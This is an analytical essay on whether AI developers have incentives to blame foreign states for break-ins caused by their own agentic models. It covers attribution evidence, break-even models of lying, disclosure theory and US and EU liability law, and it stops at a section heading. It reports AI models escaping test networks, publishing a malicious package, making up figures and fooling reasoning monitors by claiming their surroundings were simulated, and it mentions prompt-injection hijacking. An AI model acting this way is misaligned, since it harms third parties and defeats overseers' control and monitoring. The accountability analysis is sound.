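# Do AI developers have reason to blame foreign states for what their own models did?

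## What a developer can say after an incident, and who can check it

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large language models and sell access to them. Customers increasingly run these models as agents, which plan a task and then browse, write code and operate other software with little supervision. Some agents have done damage, and a few have broken into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the task. Security specialists call working out who or what carried out a break-in attribution, and a careful attribution includes a stated degree of confidence. When an agent is involved, investigators must identify any people behind the break-in and also determine whether the model took a harmful step that no person told it to take, which is known as autonomous action. The developer usually has the best evidence of whether this happened. Because the answer can also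 expose it to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, the developer may have reason to prefer a hostile foreign government as the culprit over its own product.

### Four accounts of one break-in

In a hypothetical case, an intruder gets into a medicine distributor's network over a weekend. On Monday, security staff find several thousand commands in the logs, a set of copied passwords, and a database export that went to a rented server abroad. The pace and style of the commands suggest an AI agent, and for some days the staff have no other evidence of the source. Then an AI developer compares the times of the commands with its own records, concludes that the agent ran on its model, and has to make a public statement. It could give any of four accounts of what happened.

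The developer could say that a foreign government directed the model through an ordinary account. An intelligence officer would have signed up under a false name, paid the bill and told the model to break in, perhaps presenting the job as a security test. This is the most straightforward form of state misuse, in which a government, or a group working for one, directs an AI system to do harm.

After an incident, a developer could say that a foreign government stole the model or hijacked it. Theft means copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and running them on the thief's own machines. An attacker can hijack a model without stealing it, by planting instructions in an email or web page that somebody else's agent will read and follow. This is called prompt injection. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that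 reads such an instruction on a page and begins sending out data, although the person who deployed it had a legitimate purpose.

A developer could say that the model acted on its own. In this account, a customer or someone on the developer's staff gave the model a harmless task, and when the permitted method failed, the model tried one that wasn't permitted.

Or it could say that somebody set up a test wrongly. Developers measure hacking ability by having models attack practice targets, usually on a network that isn't connected to the internet. If someone leaves it connected, a practice attack can hit a real firm.

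An external explanation places the cause of an incident outside the firm. State misuse, theft and hijacking all place it with a foreign state. A faulty test can also be an external explanation if a contractor built the test. Of the causes considered here, only autonomous action by the model leaves the developer without an external explanation.

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an example. A contractor's test network, which both firms thought was closed, was open to the internet. One of the models under test, Claude Mythos 5, then found a free email provider, registered an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. The set-up was at fault, and the model also did things that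 no person had told it to do, so a company can choose which of these facts to emphasize.

The same goes for the medicines distributor. A foreign officer might tell the agent to map the network and do no more, and the agent might then export the database unprompted. "A state did it" would be true but incomplete, because it would leave out a fault in a model that every other customer is also using. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and traces incidents to a chain of causes of three kinds: how people built and trained the system, what circumstances and inputs it met, and what errors it made in reading, deciding and acting. A successful prompt injection can involve all three, since the software failed to filter incoming text, an attacker planted the instruction, and the model treated it as a genuine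 request. A foreign state and the developer's design can therefore both contribute to the same incident.

### Who holds which records

The victim can see the agent's commands, its network traffic and the addresses it came from. As Chocron and colleagues point out, none of that identifies the company whose model was running, the session or the account behind it. More of this data does not help much. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers more than 17,000 logged events from an intrusion that July, and the company still could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model or one that anybody can download. Some victims do not notice the intrusion at all. Claude models entered three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed.

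When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can log every request, including the prompt, the answer, the time and the account. It does not see the agent's tools, the software around the agent, or what happened on the victim's machines. Linking a break-in to an account therefore takes both the developer's logs and the victim's records.

Usually, only the developer can also read the model's reasoning, the working text it writes before it acts. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, even paying customers receive a summary at most, and on many models the field is blank unless they ask for the summary. The full reasoning is sent back to the customer in encrypted form, which Anthropic's servers decrypt. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse, but it also means that an innocent customer whose agent misbehaved cannot publish the reasoning in its own defence.

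The records a cloud provider holds depend on what it sells. A provider that rents out computing power knows how much each customer uses because it has to bill them, as GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes. But *Compute Monitoring*, a law article, describes how encryption and contracts keep providers from accessing customers' data, and how American constitutional limits on searches might apply to a provider that monitored customers on the government's behalf. *Governing Through the Cloud* nonetheless proposes that providers act as record keepers and verifiers for regulators. For the medicines distributor, billing records might show a burst of activity over the weekend, but they would not show who asked for what.

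A cloud provider that resells a developer's model may know much more. For some models on its Bedrock service, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and does not share them with the models' developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Those developers would have to ask Amazon for the records. Under a different setting, which AWS made a condition of access to certain models, the developer gets the data too.

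Governments, too, mostly have to ask the developer for evidence. An intelligence agency may have intercepted the foreign service's messages, which could confirm or refute a claim about that state, but agencies seldom publish such material. To get prompts and reasoning, officials need the developer's cooperation or the legal power to compel disclosure. After Anthropic's disclosure, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered several questions, including what task prompts the models had received and what their reasoning showed. A government has the whole record when it runs the test itself, as the UK AI Security Institute did with OpenAI and Anthropic models in July 2026. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents, singles out the institute's report because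 it gives the total number of runs (122) as well as the number that went wrong (10).

Set against the four accounts, with theft and hijacking apart because they leave different traces, the records fall out like this:

| Account | Record that would bear it out | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A state used an ordinary account | Prompts ordering the break-in; payment and connection details leading to a government | Developer; an intelligence agency for the link to the government |
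| A state stole the model | Traces of copying on the developer's network; no matching requests in its logs | Developer |
| A state hijacked a customer's agent | The planted instruction, in text the agent read | Developer; the customer; whoever runs the page or mailbox |
| The model acted on its own | A prompt that does not ask for the harmful step, with the reasoning and actions that followed | Developer; the customer, without the full reasoning |
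| Somebody set up a test wrongly | Network settings; instructions for the test | Developer; the testing contractor |

Theft looks like the hardest of these for an outsider to check, since part of the proof is an absence in a private log.

A developer that says it cannot tell what happened may well be right, because its records have gaps. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, so they may be gone if a victim notices late. Some approved customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps nothing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that, under a safety system it was testing with such customers, staff will not see the content even when automated checks flag it. They learn only the type of activity and how serious it looks. A model running on the attacker's own hardware, whether the attacker stole it or downloaded it lawfully,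 sends the developer nothing. When an agent is hijacked, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes, the manipulated text may exist only before or during the agent's run and be gone by the time anyone investigates.

These gaps mostly concern customers' use. When a developer runs its own tests and training, no customer has a copy of the prompts and often no reseller is involved, so the company may hold the only complete record of what its model did. A harmful step is also hardest to blame on a user in these runs.

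### Who did it, and why it happened

A correct account of who or what carried out an incident can still be wrong about why it happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate attribution and cause separately for 18 incidents, which they group into 16 rows. Their attribution score is their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions, and their causal score is their confidence in the stated reason. They rate causal confidence "high" only where there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

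The scores are much higher for attribution than for causal explanation. Attribution is high in 13 of the 16 rows and between high and medium in one more. Causal explanation is high in only one row, an academic experiment on pricing agents; it is medium in seven and low in eight. In one of the low cases, nobody doubts that an OpenAI model in training used a leaked access key, failed to get the data it was looking for, and made up nine figures, but the reason it did so is still a guess.

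Those attribution scores overstate how well the field can attribute incidents, though. Lemieux and Abouzeid left out incidents in which a person directed the misuse, and most of their cases are easy to attribute because a developer chose to disclose what its own model did. Their table has only one case from ordinary deployment, in which an agent with an anonymous operator published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer. That case scores low on both counts and is the one most like the break-in at the medicines distributor.

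To blame a state, a developer has to establish that the agent ran on its model, that a person ordered the harmful act, and that this person worked for a particular government. The developer may be able to confirm the first point from logs in an afternoon, while the evidence for the third may be a payment trail and a resemblance to earlier hackers. If a press statement expresses "high confidence" without specifying which of these points it means, readers may assume it applies to all three.

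Explanations are also harder for outsiders to check, because logs alone may not be enough. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. The public notices described what could happen but omitted the details that would have explained why the model complied. Investigators may need to run the same version of the model again under the same conditions, and only the developer of a commercial model can allow that. Anthropic did this for its own incidents by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended. In September, it also blamed the same models' biased reasoning and recklessness for the same acts, and conceded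 that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

### Three strengths of the suspicion

The suspicion that developers favour foreign culprits can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that developers lie. In this scenario, a company's investigators have read the prompts and know that nobody ordered the break-in, but the company blames a foreign intelligence service anyway. Proof would have to come from internal documents, a whistleblower or records that contradict the company's statement. The accused government would know the truth, but its denial would be weak evidence because guilty governments also deny involvement.

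A weaker version is that developers stop looking once a convenient answer appears. In the case of the medicines distributor, staff might trace the account to a foreign address and a familiar hacking group, write that up, and never check whether the prompts had asked for the database export. The public would then blame the wrong culprit for the worst part of the damage, even though nobody had lied. Naming a state when the developer's own model acted without direction is a false state attribution, whether the developer lied or ended its inquiry too soon. Anthropic's revised account makes this kind of carelessness plausible. The company's first search also missed a fourth incident, and it attributes the shortcomings of both the search and the early analysis partly to its wish to disclose quickly. But Anthropic found and published both errors itself, and no foreign state figured in either account,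 so the episode is better evidence that first accounts are unreliable than that developers slant them.

The mildest version is that developers publish readily only when the answer suits them. They report on foreign spies quickly and in detail, but report on their own models late, thinly or not at all. Even if every sentence in these reports were true, the public would get a lopsided picture. Ezell and colleagues think that developers "have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally". Lemieux and Abouzeid use the term "corporate epistemic control" to mean that the organisation operating the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. Outsiders can compare the speed and detail of the two kinds of report, but they can't count the reports that developers never wrote.

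A wrong answer does the most harm when two states are already in a crisis. Suppose the distributor supplies one country's army, and the developer blames another country whose warships are facing the first country's navy. Ministers in the first country may read the break-in as the start of an attack and respond within hours. The accused government, knowing it gave no order, may see the accusation as a pretext. The prompts that could settle the matter are on a private company's servers, and corrections come slowly. Anthropic took nearly six weeks to revise its explanation in a case that involved no foreign government. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because if a state gave the order and the developer reports an accident, the attacker is free to continue.

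## Theory: when blaming a state would pay

In the case of the medicines distributor, suppose the developer knows from its logs that the model broke in on its own. The developer can admit this or blame a hostile state. A simple calculation shows when blaming a state would harm the developer less than admitting what happened.

### The break-even point

If the public believes that the model acted on its own, the developer loses A through cancelled contracts, lawsuits and new regulation. If the public believes that a state misused the model, the developer loses B. If the developer falsely blames a state, someone exposes the lie with probability q, and the developer then loses A plus a penalty P for lying.

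Telling the truth costs A for certain. Lying costs B with probability 1 − q and A + P with probability q, so on average it is cheaper when

(1 − q)B + q(A + P) < A

Subtracting B from both sides and collecting the terms in q gives

q < (A − B) / (A − B + P)

The top of the fraction is what the developer saves if nobody finds out. With invented figures of A = 100, B = 40 and P = 90, the break-even value of q is 60/150, or 0.40. A developer that put the risk of exposure at 20% would expect to lose 70 by lying and 100 by telling the truth. If B rises to 80, the break-even value drops to 20/110, or about 0.18. If B is at least as large as A, the developer gains nothing by lying, even if the lie is never exposed.

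When exposure is unlikely, only a very large penalty deters lying. If A is 100, B is 40 and the chance of exposure is 10%, P would have to exceed 540 to make lying the worse choice. At a 20% chance, P would only have to exceed 240, which is one argument for giving outsiders access to the records as well as raising fines.

Employees also add to q. If 20 people have seen the logs, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. That is below the 0.40 in the first example but well above the 0.18 in the second. The formula also counts a loss in three years the same as a loss today, but a company about to sell shares may care much less about the later one.

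### What goes into A and B

B combines two opposite effects on the developer's reputation for security. If state hackers used its model for weeks, customers may conclude that its checks on new accounts are weak, which makes B larger. But they may also conclude that the developer is good at detection if it caught the hackers, which makes B smaller. Which effect is stronger probably depends a lot on who noticed the hackers. The medicines distributor's own staff found the break-in, so the developer would get little credit for vigilance.

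Security specialists disagree about how much credit such disclosures deserve. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the market research firm Forrester, describes a profession split between people who learn from AI companies' reports on attackers and people who dismiss the reports as marketing. *Nightmare Fuel*, an article on the consumer technology site iDrop News, is harsher about Anthropic's 2025 report that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool. It treats the report as an admission that a public product had helped to hack businesses and government agencies, and it complains that the response took at least ten days. Experiments about blame give some evidence of how large B is on balance.

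B also depends on what the state supposedly did. Customers would probably forgive a developer sooner for being fooled by a false name on a sign-up form than for letting the model's weights be stolen. If B were 90 for a theft story, the break-even value of q would be only 0.10. Outsiders would find a theft story hard to check, but falsely admitting to a theft would do the developer a lot of damage, so a developer looking for a foreign culprit has more reason to claim ordinary misuse.

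Naming a rival state can bring political gains, which lower B. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an argument that the United States should ban Chinese models because they might contain hidden backdoors and undercut American competitors. The article accepts both premises but calls the conclusion simplistic. A story about Chinese hackers would still help anyone making that case, and a ban would remove some of an American developer's competitors. The gain isn't certain, because the developer may lose sales in the accused country, and officials whose own intelligence contradicts the accusation may not welcome it.

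A developer's wish to look technically advanced mostly affects A. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face while being tested. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI presented a failure of its controls as proof of how capable its models were: "The apology doubles as an advertisement." Klonick does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach. Even the head of Hugging Face called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" If enough customers and investors react like that, A falls, and the developer has less reason to invent a foreign attacker.

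Klonick also reports reactions that would raise A. Jake Williams of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. The day after the announcement, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to build ways to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

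The table puts an invented size on each of these motives and keeps P at 90.

| Situation | A | B | Lying pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Customers see weak defences | 100 | 80 | 0.18 |
| Customers admire the detection work | 100 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Naming a rival state brings political support | 100 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Acting alone makes the model look advanced | 70 | 40 | 0.25 |
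| Both accounts make the model look equally advanced | 70 | 10 | 0.40 |

The last row matches the first because only the difference between A and B matters. Spies presumably choose good tools, so an account of state misuse may also make a model look advanced. To the extent that it does, the wish to look advanced gives a developer no reason to prefer either account.

If B exceeds A, the incentive reverses. A developer whose weights really were stolen by a state might prefer to say that its model had malfunctioned. With B at 130 and A at 100, that lie would benefit the developer whenever the chance of exposure was below 0.25.

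### What an audience should infer

Anyone reading the developer's statement has to estimate how likely it is to be true. Suppose that 60 of every 100 incidents are state misuse, and the developers say so. In the other 40, the model acted on its own, and half of the developers falsely blame a state. The public then hears 80 claims of state misuse, of which 60, or 75%, are true. It also hears 20 admissions that the model acted on its own, all of them true because, on these assumptions, no developer gains from a false confession.

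The result depends on the assumed share of state misuse. If only 30 incidents in 100 were state misuse, the public would hear 30 true attributions and 35 false ones, so 46% of claims would be right. Nobody knows the real share. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their collection of incidents can't be used to estimate even the rate of autonomous ones, because it includes only cases that somebody both noticed and disclosed. If embarrassment kept half of the developers that states really did exploit from saying so, the original 75% would fall to 60%.

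A sceptical audience also makes lying less attractive. Suppose people give a state attribution 75% credence when it comes out and react in proportion. The developer's loss is then 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55, compared with 40 if the story were fully believed. The break-even chance of exposure, q, falls from 0.40 to 1/3. If q is exactly 1/3, lying and confessing have the same expected loss, so it is stable for half of the developers to lie. All of them would lie if q were below about 0.29, and none would if it were above 0.40.

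False blame harms honest developers. A company that a state really did exploit also loses 55 when it tells the truth, 15 more than it would if nobody lied. It therefore has a reason to want an outside check that it could pass and a liar couldn't.

### When silence is bad news

A developer can also say nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, independently explained in 1981 why that should not help. They assumed that sellers can withhold evidence but can't fake it, that publishing it is free, and that buyers know the seller has it.

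Suppose five developers would lose 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 if their incident logs came out. If all five stay silent, the public assumes each faces the average loss, 60, so the developers facing 20 and 40 do better by publishing. The average among the silent developers is now 80, so the one facing 60 publishes too. That raises the average to 90, and the developer facing 80 publishes. Only the developer facing 100 is still silent, so the public can infer that silence means the worst incident. Economists call this process unravelling.

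This chain of disclosures stops early if outsiders can't tell whether a firm has any evidence, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If half of all developers have no usable logs, and their incidents have the same average cost of 60, the developers facing 80 and 100 can stay silent and be mistaken for them. The public's best estimate of a silent developer's cost is then about 69, so the developer with the worst case saves 31 by keeping quiet.

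AI developers seem to fit Dye's case better than the earlier one, because their records have gaps. When Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that its systems had been breached, it did not know whose model was responsible. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI realised on July 20 that the model was its own and announced this the next day. On July 19, an outsider could not have known whether OpenAI was hiding its model's role or was unaware of it. The answer was unclear even within the company, since one team had noticed agents behaving badly in late May and the warning had not led to an adequate response.

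A developer also has no fixed date by which it must either report an incident or look suspicious. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) extends Dye's reasoning to news that a firm might receive at any time, so its silence is always ambiguous. A reporting law could set a deadline, but LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the US state laws on AI incident reporting arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach and that they require very little information anyway.

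Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if they later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses no estimate. If so, the result applies more to shareholder lawsuits than to fines paid to a government. It also concerns withheld evidence, whereas P is a penalty for a false statement.

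A developer may also be unsure which account its audience would prefer. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) examines non-disclosure under that kind of uncertainty. An investor might be pleased to learn that a model can break into a company unaided, while a hospital using the same model might cancel its contract. A developer that needs both has a reason to say as little as possible.

### Stopping the inquiry early

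A similar calculation applies to a developer that doesn't lie but ends its inquiry too soon. Suppose the investigators in the medicines case suspect a familiar hacking group but see a 30% chance that the model acted without orders. A full inquiry would cost 6 and settle the matter, and they would report whatever it found. With A at 100 and B at 40, the expected cost of a full inquiry is 6 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 64.

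If the developer stops and names the state, it loses 40 immediately. If the account is wrong and someone exposes it, the total loss rises to 130, which is the full A plus a penalty of 30, smaller than before because the mistake was honest. That adds 90 with probability 0.3q, so the expected loss from stopping is 40 + 27q. This is less than 64 whenever q is below 0.89, whereas a deliberate lie was worthwhile only when q was below 0.40.

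These figures are also invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. A developer loses less by being careless than by lying as long as the public punishes honest mistakes less than lies, and carelessness also saves the developer the expense of an inquiry. Nobody has to make this calculation, since tired staff with a plausible answer and a press deadline may stop investigating without considering what the answer is worth to the company.

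Thorough inquiries into AI agents can be large. Anthropic began its first search for incidents on July 23, 2026, went through about 141,000 evaluation runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. After learning that this search had missed one, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The larger search found nothing else as serious.

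Automated reviewers can also accept a convenient explanation. In the same investigation, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the most serious of the four incidents because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and they accepted this reasoning.

Harsher enforcement may make such inquiries rarer. Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that spends money to detect whether a firm has withheld information and fines it if so. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also discourages firms from gathering the information. For an AI developer, that could mean keeping logs for less time or rerunning a suspicious session fewer times. A penalty for withholding findings would prevent neither, because the developer would have no findings to withhold.

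### Published models of blame

Political scientists and economists have modelled blame for cyberattacks with governments in mind. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker may be vulnerable to blame, meaning that an accusation would hurt it, and the victim may not know whether it is. If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g, which can include a reputation for strength. If it blames an attacker that isn't vulnerable, it loses C, partly because the accusation advertises the victim's own weakness. If it says nothing, it loses n, for instance through public anger. A victim that can't tell which kind of attacker it faces should go public if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable is higher than (C − n) / (g + C).

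With invented values of 50 for C, 10 for n and 30 for g, the victim needs to be at least 50% confident. If public anger raises n to 30, 25% is enough. Edwards and colleagues see this pressure in the American response to the 2016 theft of Democratic Party emails. The government publicly blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work. The same pressure could lead a developer to name a culprit before it has finished investigating.

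The game covers accidents, since a victim that mistakenly believes a state caused one will blame it under the same conditions. But the article explicitly excludes victims who accuse someone they know to be innocent. It also doesn't cover a company whose own product may have done the damage. The accuser in the game is the victim of the attack, whereas an AI developer is usually neither the target nor a neutral witness.

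*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked and decides whether to retaliate. It may perceive an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for break-ins at military networks that were carried out by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate.

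The main result is that when one country attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. A hacker who wants to pose as somebody else does best, other things equal, to imitate a country that is already aggressive and easy to identify. A developer inventing a culprit would probably choose the same kind of country, since people are less likely to question an accusation against a usual suspect. Autonomous agents should also give attackers cover. If models often break into networks unprompted, a government can hope that investigators will mistake its attack for another malfunction.

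Baliga and colleagues also find that better evidence can weaken deterrence. In their example, American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, though they can't always find it. An attack without the code then looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less readily, and the probability of a North Korean attack rises from one in four to one in three. Similarly, if it became normal for developers to publish the prompts behind a state attribution, people could come to doubt any attribution without them, including true ones from companies whose logs had expired.

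In this model, though, every real attack has an attacker who chose it and whom the threat of punishment might have stopped. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a business that tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent ends up harassing customers. Nobody in that example made a choice that retaliation could deter. In the model, the defender's signal also comes straight from the evidence, with no company deciding what to release. A later model, in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), lets the defender send messages that the other side can't verify, but these are about its power to retaliate, not about who was responsible.

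The biggest difference may be who suffers from a mistake. The defender in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* suffers a loss when it punishes an innocent country, so it wants to identify the attacker correctly. A developer that names the wrong country loses P if someone finds out. Any retaliation harms the government that believed the developer and the country it retaliates against.

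## What the law and insurance contracts reward

Lawsuits, fines and insurance payouts are part of both A (the developer's loss if people believe the model acted on its own) and B (its loss if they believe a state misused the model). Lost customers and lost political favour are hard to measure, but legal costs and insurance payouts follow written rules, so anyone can check whether blaming a foreign state would lower the developer's bill. A false story is also more likely to be exposed in a lawsuit than at a press conference, because the other side can demand the logs.

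### A spy in the chain of causes

If the medicines distributor sues the developer for negligence in an American court, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The developer can answer that the real cause was a foreign intelligence officer's decision to break in. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that a court treats as ending the first party's legal responsibility.

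A crime generally doesn't have that effect if the first party should have foreseen it and guarded against it. A landlord who leaves the street door unlocked after a run of burglaries usually can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. AI developers publish warnings about state hackers, so they would struggle to call an attack by them unforeseeable. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, also requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights from theft. That description would count against a developer that blamed a foreign state for a theft.

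The attacker's skill may help the developer more than the attacker's guilt does. The developer only has to take reasonable care, and a jury might accept that ordinary checks would not have stopped an intelligence service with a convincing false identity. The developer would then owe nothing, because it wasn't careless. If the model acted alone, the developer could similarly argue that it had tested the model thoroughly and that nobody could have predicted the break-in. But jurors may be less willing to excuse a company for failing to predict what its own product would do.

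### Splitting the bill with an absent state

If the developer was partly at fault, the court has to decide how much of the loss the developer pays. Suppose the distributor lost $100 million, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the foreign state and 30% on the developer. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the developer pays $30 million and the distributor has to get the other $70 million from the state. Under joint and several liability, the distributor can collect the whole $100 million from the developer, which must then try to recover $70 million from the state.

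If the model acted on its own and nobody else was at fault, the developer pays $100 million under either rule. Blaming a state therefore saves the developer $70 million under several liability and nothing under joint and several liability.

Anyone who has to collect from a foreign state will probably get nothing. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act blocks most lawsuits against foreign governments. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, a Maryland man sued over spyware that the Ethiopian government had allegedly put on his computer. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2017 because the exception he relied on covers only wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, and part of this one had happened abroad. A claimant who wins still has to find property of the foreign state that a court will let them seize.

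American states use different rules. Arizona mostly follows several liability, and its juries can assign fault to parties that could never have been sued, which would include an immune government. In California, liability is several only for harms such as pain and suffering, and joint for financial losses, so the distributor could collect its full $100 million from a developer that shared the blame. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, would further limit what a firm gains by blaming others, because a firm that failed to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong would pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

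A developer that doesn't know where it will be sued has to discount the saving. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that several liability will apply, blaming the state saves it 0.4 × $70 million, or $28 million, on average. If the jury would put only 40% of the fault on the state, perhaps because the developer had ignored warnings, the average saving falls to $16 million.

### Laws about AI that acts on its own

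California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity", which presumably includes a foreign government.

AB 316 gives the developer some reason to blame a state, but less than it first appears to. It doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before, and the distributor would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it leaves available. These include evidence on foreseeability, so a developer may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, which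 is close to the excuse that the law forbids. Even without AB 316, "the AI did it" probably wouldn't have persuaded many courts.

Two bills in other states would create a much stronger incentive. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), bill A8833, would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model, so developers would have to pay however careful they had been. This would apply when the model does something that would be negligent, criminal or otherwise wrongful if an adult human did it, and when neither the user nor any firm that modified the model or built software around it intended this or could reasonably have anticipated it. Developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that a model lacks a human mind, because courts would presume the mental state that a person behaving the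 same way would have had.

If the model broke into the distributor's network on its own, the developer would owe the full $100 million, however careful it had been. If a foreign officer ordered the break-in, strict liability would not apply, because the user intended the harm. The distributor would then have to prove negligence and might recover nothing.

The bill's wording also affects which story would help the developer. An officer with an ordinary account is a user who intended the harm, and a thief running stolen weights probably is too. But when a state hijacks a customer's agent through prompt injection, the user is the innocent customer. Blaming the state would not be enough, because the developer would also have to argue that the customer should have anticipated the hijacking. In the developer's own tests, the developer is the user, so it could escape strict liability only by showing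 that it had intended or should have anticipated the break-in, which would nearly amount to admitting negligence.

One condition for liability is that no user intended what the model did, so the injured party would presumably have to prove this. The prompts that could prove it are in the developer's logs. The bill contains no presumption against a developer that has lost or deleted them, so a developer that deletes its logs after thirty days could benefit.

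The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), bill H8052, has a similar structure with two important changes. It covers developers of any size, including those that only fine-tune an existing model. And the developer is not liable if the model's conduct resulted from negligence by the user or an intermediary, as well as when one of them intended it. A developer sued under H8052 could blame a customer for giving an agent too many permissions, which is easier to support than blaming a foreign spy and carries no diplomatic risk.

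Neither bill is law. BillTrack50's page *NY A08833* (2025) lists the bill's last action as a referral to the New York Assembly's science and technology committee on January 7, 2026. In Rhode Island, a committee recommended on March 26, 2026 that the House hold the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Many bills there go no further after that recommendation.

The sponsors had a sensible reason for the condition about users. What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, quotes Senator Victoria Gu describing an earlier version of the Rhode Island bill as narrowly focused on accidental harm that "the user never intended". When a user does intend the harm, the victim can ordinarily sue the user. But if the user is a foreign intelligence officer, the victim can't sue the officer's government with any real hope of payment, and so loses the developer as a defendant without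 gaining a useful one.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected to H8052, writing to legislators that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how others use it. This is right for a model that people download and run themselves, but much less convincing for one that runs on the developer's own servers.

### The European rule on third parties

The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product. Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act helped to cause the damage. If a defective model and a foreign spy together caused a $100 million loss, the developer would owe all of it, even if the spy were far more to blame. The developer also couldn't limit this liability in its contracts.

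The directive applies to products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. It does not cover models released earlier, although a substantially modified version might count as a new product.

The directive's protection is narrower than Article 13 alone suggests. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for lost professional data or for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The medicines distributor is a company, so it couldn't claim. A patient who fell seriously ill because a medicine arrived late could sue the developer if they could trace the illness to a defect in the model.

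Blaming a foreign state could still help a developer argue that its model was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how it could reasonably be expected to be used. A developer might argue that a model which obeyed a skilled impostor had no defect. This would be harder to argue about a model that broke into a network during a harmless task, because the directive requires courts to presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Article 13 matters only after the claimant has established a defect.

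The directive does make a false account riskier to maintain. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but an empty log no longer automatically helps it. New York's A8833 has no equivalent provision.

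One further exception concerns models that a company has never released. A developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which refers to commercial use in the Union. A firm whose unreleased model did damage in Europe might rely on this exception whether a state stole the model or the model escaped from a test in California, so the exception gives the firm no reason to prefer either explanation.

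### Which incidents California wants to hear about

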